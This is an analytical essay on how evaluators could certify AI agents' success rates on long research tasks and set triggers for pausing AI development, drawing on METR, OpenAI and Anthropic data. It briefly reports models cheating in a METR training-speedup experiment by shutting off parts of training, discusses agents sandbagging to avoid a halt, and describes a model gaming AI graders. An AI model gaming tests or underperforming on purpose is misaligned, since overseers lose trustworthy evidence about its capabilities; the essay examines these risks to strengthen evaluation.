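An agreement to halt AI development would have to specify whose prior to use. Someone who wants a halt would favour a prior that makes the agent look reliable, since certification triggers the halt, while a developer that wants to continue would favour a pessimistic one. Starting from a uniform prior avoids this dispute but saves only one trial.

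### Counting interventions per hour

Companies already run agents on real work for far more hours than any test suite provides. If people step in at a constant rate r per hour of task length, the chance that no one steps in during T hours is e^(−rT). When no one has stepped in, setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper bound on r of about 3/T, which is the rule of three with hours in place of trials.

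Showing that an agent needs at most one intervention per 40-hour week therefore takes about 120 hours without an intervention, or three weeks' worth of tasks. If people stepped in three times, it would take about 310 hours. But one intervention a week is far from dependable autonomy. At that rate, the agent has only a 37 percent chance of completing a given 40-hour task untouched. High success rates require much rarer interventions:

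| Chance of completing a 40-hour task untouched | Highest rate allowed | Hours needed without an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | one in 40 hours | 120 |
| 80% | one in 179 hours | 537 |
| 95% | one in 780 hours | 2,336 |
| 99% | one in 3,980 hours | 11,923 |

Real use could supply these hours quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026). At that pace, the agents of 100 researchers would run for 12,000 hours in less than three days. But these are hours of running time, and the table uses hours of human work. Many of the running hours may also go to short jobs, which are evidence about the fifth day of a project only if the hazard stays constant.

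### What OpenAI and Google have found

OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, examined tasks that its researchers gave to agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose, but in the last six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. Counting only unassisted successes, as certification for unsupervised work requires, the success rate on those tasks was less than half the rate that includes assisted ones.

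In its November update, OpenAI estimated unaided success directly. It found that the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and October, the rate was 69 percent for communication tasks, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

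Assuming a constant hazard, the October figures correspond to about one failure or intervention every four to five hours of task length. Certifying 99 percent success on 40-hour tasks would require that rate to fall by a factor of roughly 700 to 1,100. OpenAI required at least 50 sessions for each point on its September chart. If a figure of about 35 percent were based on only 50 tasks, its upper confidence bound would be about 49 percent, so evaluators could rule out even an 80 percent success rate on delegated tasks of that length, provided that the classifier's verdicts were correct.

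Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds alone.

### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), used the company data to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what agents can do. He puts the 80 percent horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for researchers' ambiguous task descriptions, impossible tasks, and errors in the agents' tools.

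If we place OpenAI's two October figures at the middle of their ranges, a logistic curve through them gives a similar result, with a 50 percent horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. The exact match is luck, since both ranges lie far above 16 minutes. Still, the 80 percent horizon comes out in minutes without Naam's adjustment.

Naam then compares these figures with an estimate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's data, the 80 percent horizon doubled for every gain of about five points on the index. Extending that relation to current models gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. By his account, the original *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly, overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

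Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths are the times newcomers need, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may need only a tenth as long. After a tenfold correction, the gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold. Some of the remainder could come from extrapolating the index beyond the models METR has measured, and some from the messiness of real work, which Naam emphasises. His data support the conclusion that benchmark horizons do not translate directly into success on a laboratory's own tasks, but they do not establish how large the discrepancy is when task lengths are measured the same way.

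Naam's stronger point is about growth rates. He notes that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so it would soon close if real horizons grew as fast as the forecasts assume. But he finds that OpenAI's real 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly than that from June to October. Four months is a short period, however, and the kinds of work that researchers delegate changed over the year.

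His adjustment also measures something different from what a certificate would. Leaving out a task that nobody could solve is reasonable, because it resembles a broken test task. But ambiguous requests and faulty tools are part of ordinary research, and an agent left alone for a week has to cope with them, so the task population should include them when the claim is about unsupervised work.

### Which tasks people delegate

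Records of real use cover only the tasks that people chose to give to agents. People mostly delegate tasks they expect the agent to complete, so the recorded success rate can be far higher than the rate on all the work. Suppose a laboratory has equal numbers of routine and novel tasks, and an agent succeeds on 95 percent of the routine ones and 20 percent of the novel ones. Its success rate on all the work would be 57.5 percent. If researchers delegate every routine task but only a tenth of the novel ones, the recorded rate would be about 88 percent.

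The record can also improve while the agent stays the same. If OpenAI's researchers delegated only the monitoring of training runs (79 percent success) and code for serving models (25 percent), increasing monitoring from a fifth to two-fifths of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36 to 47 percent. OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

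Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A researcher may give an agent a task it will probably fail, because little is lost by trying. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. Without a record of the tasks people kept for themselves, evaluators can't tell which effect is larger.

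### Stepping in before a failure shows

If a researcher corrects an agent halfway through a task and the task succeeds, we don't know whether the agent would have failed without help or noticed the error itself. Suppose an agent attempts tasks that total 1,000 hours in length, with 2 outright failures and 20 interventions. Counting only the outright failures gives one failure per 500 hours and a 92 percent chance of completing a 40-hour task, while counting the interventions as failures too gives one per 45 hours and a 41 percent chance.

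The smaller count would be fair only if people stepped in at random moments, but they tend to step in when something looks wrong. Evaluators can treat interventions like disputed runs and count them against whichever claim they want to make.

An agent may also go without interventions because nobody was watching it. The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had daily peaks averaging at least four agents running at once, and according to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. If supervisors notice only half of an agent's failures, the bound on its failure rate doubles, and showing that it fails at most once per 40 hours takes 240 hours without an intervention instead of 120. As people come to trust an agent and check it less, the intervention rate falls even if the agent hasn't improved.

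Some failures surface only after someone has accepted the work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after finding a sign error that undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. A count of successes on the day of release would have included all of these manuscripts.

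Evaluators could avoid much of this by drawing tasks at random from a laboratory's log as work came in and letting every run finish without intervention. Every failed attempt at a week-long task would delay real work, and some tasks are too risky to leave unsupervised, so a laboratory has reasons to refuse. Rechecking finished work would be less disruptive. If independent reviewers checked 299 randomly chosen results that researchers had accepted and found no faults, they would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 99 percent of the accepted work was sound. They would still know nothing about the work that researchers had rejected, rescued or never delegated.

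## How long the evidence takes to collect

Records of real use leave out the work that researchers never give to an agent, so evaluators still need test tasks to certify an agent on all of a laboratory's research. Building and checking hundreds of long tasks takes months, and agents keep improving in the meantime.

### From a task idea to an audited result

First, someone has to write the task, which means describing the work, preparing the files and computers it needs, and deciding how to score the result. Many tasks then have to be fixed after they are checked. In its January 2026 revision, METR had to change the definitions of 40 tasks that were already in its suite.

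Next, a skilled person attempts the task while being timed. A week-long task takes a week, and hiring more people doesn't shorten the attempt, because METR counts work as a long task only if people can't easily split it. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs. People may also be unwilling to work that long without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of AI's effect on software developers' speed, in which some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to make the work faster.

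Running the agent is quicker. METR first tries the model on a small development set and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It then starts six runs of every task, about 1,000 in all. These should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs, and METR often has to restart runs. Automatic checks and people flag runs that look like cheating, and several reviewers decide the scores. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

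Research tasks can take more work to audit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR experiment in which AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. Models also cheated several times, for example by shutting off parts of the training just before it finished. An evaluator who accepted the first measurement would have counted some of these runs as successes.

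Evaluators can take many tasks through these steps in parallel. Each task has to be written first, and a second person usually attempts it only after the first has failed. The agent can run before the human timings are done, because scoring its runs doesn't require knowing the task's length. But running it early is risky, because human attempts are a good way to find broken tasks.

### The cost of 300 week-long tasks

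Certifying a 99 percent success rate requires at least about 300 tasks. If each task takes forty hours and has one human baseline, the baselines take 300 × 40 = 12,000 hours, or about six person-years. They would cost $1.8 million at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled research labour in the NanoGPT experiment. According to Lee, METR pays its baseliners at least $50 an hour. At $50 the baselines would cost $600,000, but people who can do a week of AI research may well want more.

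METR needed an average of 1.95 attempts per success on the longer collections of tasks in its original suite. If that rate held here, failed attempts would add 11,400 hours, assuming they lasted as long as successful ones. At that rate, the first three people to try would all fail on about 35 of the 300 tasks.

The agent's running costs are harder to pin down. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The average was therefore at least about $3,260 (0.4 × 2,400 + 0.1 × 23,000). The Rundown AI reported 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher, which implies at least $570 per agent workday. An agent that worked five times as fast as a person would finish a forty-hour task in one such day, so 300 runs would cost at least $170,000. In the NanoGPT experiment, METR allowed up to $10,000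 per run, which also had to cover computing. At that limit, 300 runs would cost $3 million.

The table assumes that writing and checking a task takes as long as solving it, and that auditing a run takes a reviewer half a day.

| Step | Hours of skilled work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking tasks | 12,000 | $1.8 million |
| Successful timed attempts | 12,000 | $1.8 million |
| Failed timed attempts | 11,400 | $1.7 million |
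| Running the agent once per task | none | $0.2–3.0 million |
| Grading and auditing | 1,200 | $0.2 million |
| Total | 36,600 | $5.7–8.5 million |

*Estimated cost of a 300-task test of week-long work.*

Each task would cost between $19,000 and $28,000. At that rate, the 14 tasks that can certify an 80 percent success rate would cost $0.3–0.4 million, and the 59 that can certify 95 percent would cost $1.1–1.7 million. A test for 99 percent that allows three failures needs 773 tasks and would cost $15–22 million. Running each task six times, as METR usually does, would multiply the running costs by six but add little information about new tasks.

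A large developer could afford any of these tests. At OpenAI's average rate, 100 researchers use $8.5 million of agent time, at list prices, in less than a month. A nonprofit evaluator would find the cost much harder to meet.

Time is the tighter constraint. With 30 people writing tasks and another 30 attempting them, all full-time, writing the tasks would take ten weeks and the timed attempts almost twenty. The two can overlap, so the test would take about 22 weeks, including two to run and audit the agent. Recruiting 60 suitable people could easily bring the total to six months.

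### How METR's suites ran out of hard tasks

METR has had trouble keeping its task suites hard enough for new models. Time Horizon 1.1 came ten months after the first suite, even though METR took all the added tasks from HCAST instead of writing them from scratch. Those tasks had passed quality checks since the original paper.

The larger suite lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR's progress report for December to February already described the new suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In April, Lee quoted Joel Becker of METR saying that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about measurements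 above 16 hours. The longer tasks arrived on 20 November, just under ten months after the previous suite.

People close to the measurements had not expected such fast progress. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, a METR researcher made forecasts for the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, the researcher wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative". In April, Lee used the older pace of progress to predict that models would complete week-long tasks in 2027. By November, Faisal was relaying the report that the best models could finish them.

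Saturation is a problem for measuring time horizons, which requires tasks that agents fail, but it is much less of a problem for certification. A sufficiently capable agent should pass almost every task in a suite of forty-hour tasks built to certify 99 percent success, and the tasks can stay the same length as agents improve.

The tasks used to measure horizons have to keep getting longer, which will eventually make human timing impractical. If the best models now have a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and it doubles every 3.6 months, evaluators will need tasks of about 400 hours in a year. One attempt at such a task would take a person ten weeks of full-time work and cost $60,000 at $150 an hour. A couple of months later, the horizon would be about 630 hours, and it would double again in the time a person needed to attempt one task of that length.

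### How far agents move while evaluators work

The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, comes from Faisal's account of the November update. METR's own January estimates depend on the period, at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The November figure falls between the last two. Errors in the human times probably affect it little. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could change the trend.

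A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in T months. At the November pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months.

| Work being done | Time | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and auditing an existing suite | 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
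| METR's study of Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Building 300 long tasks | 6 months | 4.1 times | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Time between METR's suites | 10 months | 10.7 times | 6.9 times | 2.9 times |

*Growth in the 50 percent time horizon while the work is under way.*

The second row refers to an investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that its AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers disclose that Anthropic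 redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Close access to a laboratory can therefore produce an answer sooner than a new task suite can, but this answer was imprecise and outsiders can't check it.

Whether six months is too long depends on the success rate that evaluators want to certify. An agent reaches even odds on week-long tasks well before it reaches 99 percent. If the best agents are at 50 percent on forty-hour tasks now, METR's logistic curve and a 3.6-month doubling time give these estimates:

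| Success rate on 40-hour tasks | Reached in, if slope is 1 | Reached in, if slope is 0.6 | Fewest tasks to certify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 12 months | 14 |
| 95% | 15 months | 25 months | 59 |
| 99% | 24 months | 40 months | 299 |

Agents reach the highest success rates last, and those rates take the most tasks to certify. Evaluators who start building a 300-task suite now could probably finish it before any agent can pass it. If they wait until agents reach 95 percent, they are much more likely to finish late.

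These lead times could turn out much shorter. They depend on the fitted curve, which is least reliable at 95 and 99 percent, and they would halve if the doubling time halved. They are also measured from publicly released models. Thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have more powerful unreleased models, and an agreement to halt development would have to cover those too.

### When a certificate goes out of date

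A test result applies to one model running with particular software and settings. When METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. GPT-4o's estimated horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 minutes under Inspect. METR suspects that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. A developer that rewrites the software around a certified agent therefore can't assume that the certified success rate still holds.

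Models also change quickly. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. Later in 2026 it listed Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models for which it had no time horizon. If a developer released a new version every two months, the result of a two-week test would describe its latest model for about six weeks. If evaluators began writing tasks only at release, two or three more versions would come out before they had a result.

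A newer version isn't always more dependable. In November, thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at extremely hard problems and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, based partly on users' reactions, but such an agent could score higher on benchmarks than its predecessor and still fail more of the work delegated to it.

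Whether an out-of-date certificate matters depends on its purpose. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs evidence about the version it is using. Under an agreement to halt development at a certain level of capability, a valid certificate shows that the level has been reached, which remains true after a new version is released. A result showing that an agent has not reached the level does expire, because the next version might reach it, so evaluators would have to repeat such tests for as long as development continued.

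### What would shorten the work

Using estimated task lengths instead of timing people would save the most. In the costed example, it would cut 23,400 hours of work and $3.5 million, and shorten the schedule from 22 weeks to about 12. At the November pace, horizons would grow by a factor of 1.7 during the test instead of 2.6. Estimating lengths doesn't affect the count of successes or the bound calculated from it, but it makes it less certain that the certificate applies to forty-hour tasks.

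Random errors in the task lengths have a modest effect. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14 percent. An error in the same direction on every task is more serious. If it were as large as the typical spread between people, it would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so tasks labeled as 40 hours might actually take 17 or 92. A factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress at the current pace, which is more than the ten weeks saved by skipping the timings.

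Timing people on a random tenth of the tasks would be a reasonable compromise. With 30 timed tasks, the human attempts, including failures, would take about 2,300 hours and cost $350,000. Given the errors that Barry found in METR's estimates and timings, this would determine the average error in the estimates to within a factor of about 1.6. The other 270 tasks would have no human success to show that they can be done, so evaluators would need to check this another way, such as by having each task's author solve it first.

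AI models might help with the estimates. For the NanoGPT experiment, METR asked Opus 4.6 how much human work each past improvement had taken and also interviewed two of the project's most active contributors. Both approaches gave about 16 hours for each one-percent gain in speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain. The interviews also showed that most of the time had gone into ideas that failed, so counting only the time spent on the successful solution would make research tasks look much shorter than they are.

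Reusing tasks would save more with every new model version. Once the 300 tasks exist, testing another model takes about two weeks and costs about $0.35–3.2 million for running and auditing. This works only while the tasks stay secret. METR's private tasks require a hosting company that keeps no data, so METR looks for one when it tests open-weight models. A developer testing its own model on its own computers could much more easily learn what the tasks contain.

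Reusing a suite also repeats any sampling error from one test to the next. Suppose successive versions all fail the same 1 percent of a laboratory's work and succeed at everything else. If the 299 tasks happen to include none of that work, every version passes. With fresh tasks, each version could still pass by luck, but one version's lucky draw would not help the next. Replacing part of the suite for each test would stop an unrepresentative draw from lasting indefinitely.

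Having AI write the tasks would save money but little time, at least in this schedule, because most of the writing overlaps with people's timed attempts. The quality is also poor so far. METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for the update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a bad sign for using them to judge open-ended work.

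The METR result doesn't show that models would fail to draft new tasks in an established format with an automatic score, which is easier than designing a useful evaluation from nothing. But people would still have to check that the tasks resembled the laboratory's work, since a model may tend to write the kinds of tasks that models do well. AI grading needs similar caution, because Thezvi says that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Evaluators can use models to flag suspicious runs, as METR does, but for now they need people to decide whether an agent completed the task.

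## Setting a pause trigger on few observations

A pause trigger is a finding, agreed in advance, that obliges a developer or a government to halt or slow AI development. Building hundreds of long tasks takes months, so evaluators may have only ten results when someone has to decide whether to pause. Suppose an agreement sets the trigger at a 95 percent success rate on week-long research tasks, and the leading agent completes 8 out of 10. The lower and upper confidence bounds on its success rate are 49 and 96 percent, so the agent might fail half of these tasks or might already meet the agreed level.

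Whether development stops depends on which rule the parties have adopted:

- The proof rule halts development when evaluators certify the level.
- The clearance rule halts development unless evaluators rule the level out.
- The marker rule halts development when agents reach an easier milestone that should come earlier.
- The acceleration rule halts development when AI research itself speeds up by an agreed factor.

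### Proof and clearance

Under the proof rule, development continues after 8 successes in 10, because the lower bound on the success rate is 49 percent, far below 95. It would continue even after 10 successes in 10, where the lower bound is only 74 percent. A developer that wants to continue therefore has an incentive to keep the task suite small. The false alarm rate is at most 5 percent, but the pause can come very late. If nobody has built enough tasks when agents reach the level, proving it will take about six more months.

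Under the clearance rule, the same record stops development because the upper bound of 96 percent is above 95 percent. A small suite therefore helps people who want a halt. With no tests at all, the upper bound is 100 percent and development also stops. The developer has a reason to pay for more tasks, because only further results can clear its agent.

| True success rate | Proof rule, 10 tasks | Clearance rule, 10 tasks | Proof rule, 59 tasks | Clearance rule, 59 tasks |
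|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 0% | 68% | 0% | 4% |
| 90% | 0% | 93% | 0.2% | 62% |
| 95% | 0% | 99% | 5% | 97% |
| 99% | 0% | 100% | 55% | 100% |

*Chance that each rule halts development when the agreed level is 95 percent.*

With ten tasks, the clearance rule would stop about two-thirds of agents whose true success rate is 80 percent. According to the curve estimates in the previous section, agents reach 80 percent on week-long tasks about 8 to 13 months before they reach 95 percent, so a false alarm could stop development that much too early. Using 59 tasks would nearly eliminate false alarms for agents at 80 percent, but the rule would still stop most agents at 90 percent.

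Setting a higher level in the agreement makes the clearance rule more lenient, because fewer failures are enough to put the agent's upper bound below it. If the agreement had named 99 percent instead of 95, the record of 8 in 10 would have cleared the agent, because its upper bound is below 99. But a single broken task could reverse that result. If one of the two failures came from a broken task, the agent would have succeeded on 8 of 9 valid tasks, its upper bound would rise to 99.4 percent, and development would stop.

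Under the clearance rule, a developer benefits when its agent fails. The developer might test the agent with poor software, or the agent might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, addresses both problems. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model sandbags, testers must find a method that overcomes it or use a conservative upper bound on the model's honest performance. Evaluators applying the clearance rule need similar safeguards, and they should audit every failure as carefully as the proof rule requires them to audit successes.

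### An earlier marker

Evaluators can also choose a milestone that agents are expected to reach before the dangerous level. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes halting development when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months. It bases this number on about how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would accept. The post describes the number as somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive. The discussion around it also gives a political reason to set a marker, since people may find it easier to agree on a future red line than on a halt today.

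By METR's logistic curve, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of two months, or about 350 hours of work, would succeed on about 90 percent of 40-hour tasks if the slope is 1, and 79 percent if it is 0.6. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach the two-month marker in about 11 months. Depending on the slope, that is 4 to 14 months before they reach 95 percent on 40-hour tasks and 13 to 29 months before they reach 99 percent. The marker therefore gives a useful warning, but nobody can say in advance how long it will be.

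It also does not settle the case of 8 successes in 10. If the agent's true success rate on week-long tasks is 80 percent, its 50 percent horizon is 160 hours with a slope of 1 and about 400 hours with a slope of 0.6. Depending on the slope, the same ten results would put the agent well short of the marker or just past it.

Measuring a two-month horizon also takes very long tasks. Five successes in five trials certify a 50 percent success rate, but five two-month tasks contain about 1,750 hours of human work, compared with 200 for five week-long tasks. It would take less human work to keep the week-long tasks and lower the required success rate, with a marker such as "certified at 50 percent on week-long tasks". The 8 successes in 10 narrowly miss this marker, because an agent with a true rate of 50 percent would do that well 5.5 percent of the time. With 20 tasks, 15 successes would be enough,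 and an agent with a true rate of 80 percent would pass about 80 percent of the time.

A suite with few tasks is therefore much less of a problem for the marker rule than for the proof rule. The marker rule's drawback is that it triggers a pause early. An agent could pass the 50 percent marker 15 to 25 months before agents reach 95 percent on the same tasks, and a developer would call most of that period a false alarm.

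### Measured acceleration

The acceleration rule is based on the speed of the research that agents contribute to, rather than on individual agents. It requires no long tasks, but it does require data on the developer's progress, most of which only the developer has. Sharing little data therefore helps the developer if others have to prove acceleration, but hurts it if the developer has to disprove acceleration. The rule can produce a false alarm when progress speeds up for reasons other than the agents, such as more computing power or new staff.

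The *Preparedness Framework* contains a version of this rule. OpenAI commits to halting further development when a model reaches the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

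The *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* post argues that this would come too late. If "several months" means six, fivefold speed already adds two and a half years' worth of progress, and the post puts the total at roughly three years. It also criticizes the framework for not defining a generation or how to compare releases. The best-measured trend the post identifies, Epoch's estimate of how quickly pre-training algorithms improve, has an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range.

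Even a twofold acceleration would mean that researchers are working far faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Training compute and better software both contribute to AI capabilities. Suppose they contributed equally before AI began to help:

1. To double overall progress while compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1.
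2. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes 3², or nine times, as much labour.
3. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more labour to keep the same pace.

Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much labour at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten times as much by now. That agrees with the speedup of about twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally report, although people judge their own productivity poorly. Under the same simple model, reaching OpenAI's fivefold threshold would require software progress nine times as fast and about 80 times as much labour. If the model is even roughly right, a fivefold trigger would come long after AI had taken over most of the work.

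### Setting the threshold from the costs

The choice among these rules is partly a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let q be the probability that an agent has reached the dangerous level, C_early the cost of halting when it hasn't, and C_late the cost of continuing when it has. The expected cost of halting is (1 − q) × C_early, and the expected cost of continuing is q × C_late. Halting is cheaper when

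q × C_late > (1 − q) × C_early

which rearranges to

q > C_early / (C_early + C_late)

The threshold for halting depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If halting too soon and continuing too long are equally bad, the parties should halt when q passes 50 percent. If continuing too long is 19 times as bad as halting too soon, they should halt when q passes 5 percent. The proof rule roughly corresponds to waiting until q is 95 percent, which makes sense only if halting too soon is 19 times as bad as continuing too long. Few people who worry enough about AI to negotiate a halt would weigh the two mistakes that way.

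The clearance rule roughly corresponds to halting when the probability that the agent has reached the level exceeds 5 percent, but the match is loose because a confidence bound doesn't give that probability. With 8 successes in 10 and a uniform prior, the probability that the true success rate is at least 95 percent is only 1.5 percent, so halting would be right only if a late halt were at least 65 times as bad as a needless one. If evaluators instead begin with even odds between an agent at 95 percent and one at 80 percent, the same results leave a 20 percent probability that the agent is at 95 percent, and halting is right if a late halt is at least about four times as bad as a needless one.

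The trigger level matters as much as the prior. For a trigger at 80 percent, the uniform prior gives a 38 percent probability that the agent has reached it, so halting is right if a late halt is more than 1.6 times as costly as a premature one. Parties who adopt the cost formula therefore have to agree on the level, the prior and the cost ratio. This is harder than agreeing on a bound, but it makes their real disagreement explicit.

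The response doesn't have to be a complete halt. Cheaper measures have a lower C_early and justify action on weaker evidence. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For illustration, suppose that continuing too long carries a one-in-ten risk of $300 billion in damage, so C_late is $30 billion, and that each response would prevent the damage:

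| Response | Cost if needless | Act when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring and security | $0.3 billion | 1% |
| Six-week delay | $3 billion | 9% |
| Long halt | $30 billion | 50% |

Given the values in the table, a 20 percent probability that the agent has reached the dangerous level would justify the monitoring and the delay but not the long halt. A pause that lets evaluators collect better evidence is worth even more than the table indicates, because the results can prevent either an unnecessary halt or a failure to halt a dangerous agent.

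A developer's estimate of C_early depends heavily on its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic account of his essay, he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If all laboratories must stop together, each loses much less ground from a false alarm, so a joint trigger can reasonably be based on weaker evidence than a voluntary one.

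### Is 99 percent the right level?

A trigger set at 99 percent success on a single attempt could come too late, because an agent can often try again. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time succeeds within three tries 99.2 percent of the time (1 − 0.2³). It needs 1.24 tries on average, so retrying adds little to the cost. An agent at 50 percent would reach 99 percent within seven tries. By the earlier estimates, agents reach 80 percent on week-long tasks 17 to 28 months before they reach 99 percent.

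The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that somebody notices every failure. Neither is safe to assume. When runs on the same task tend to end the same way, an agent that has failed once is more likely to fail again. When a failure goes unnoticed, nobody asks for another try. If d is the share of failures that a checker detects and p is the success rate on each independent try, then

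success within three tries = p × (1 + x + x²), where x = (1 − p) × d

| Agent at 80 percent per try | Success within three tries |
|---|---|
| Independent tries, all failures detected | 99.2% |
| Independent tries, 90% of failures detected | 97.0% |
| Independent tries, half of failures detected | 88.8% |
| All failures detected, correlation of 0.3 between tries | 95.0% |
| All failures detected, correlation of 0.6 between tries | 89.1% |

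*The last two rows assume that the agent's chance of success varies between tasks according to a beta distribution.*

The results for GPT-5 on mid-length tasks suggest a correlation of about 0.67, so the last row is realistic for that model. If tries were independent, the checker would have to catch more than 99 percent of failures for the agent to succeed 99 percent of the time within three tries. Retries therefore help an 80 percent agent a good deal, but usually not enough to match a 99 percent one.

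How much they add depends on the work. If an agent is trying to make a program run faster, a timer catches most failures, although random noise can still look like a gain. If it is analysing data or investigating whether a model is safe, a wrong answer can look right. A single level for "research tasks" treats these cases alike. An 80 percent trigger for work that is easy to check, with a higher one for other work, would come closer to the point at which a laboratory could hand the work over.

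The lower level is also easier to prove, since evaluators can certify it with 14 successes in 14 independent tasks. They can't use those results to certify 99 percent success within three tries without assuming independent attempts and perfect checking. To certify it directly, they would again need 299 tasks, letting the agent and its checker make up to three attempts at each and counting only whether the accepted result was right.

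### OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI has applied something close to the clearance rule. Its framework puts a model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. It based this on preliminary test results and expert assessments.

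OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, 25 days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. Under the proof rule, OpenAI would have waited those 25 days before taking these steps.

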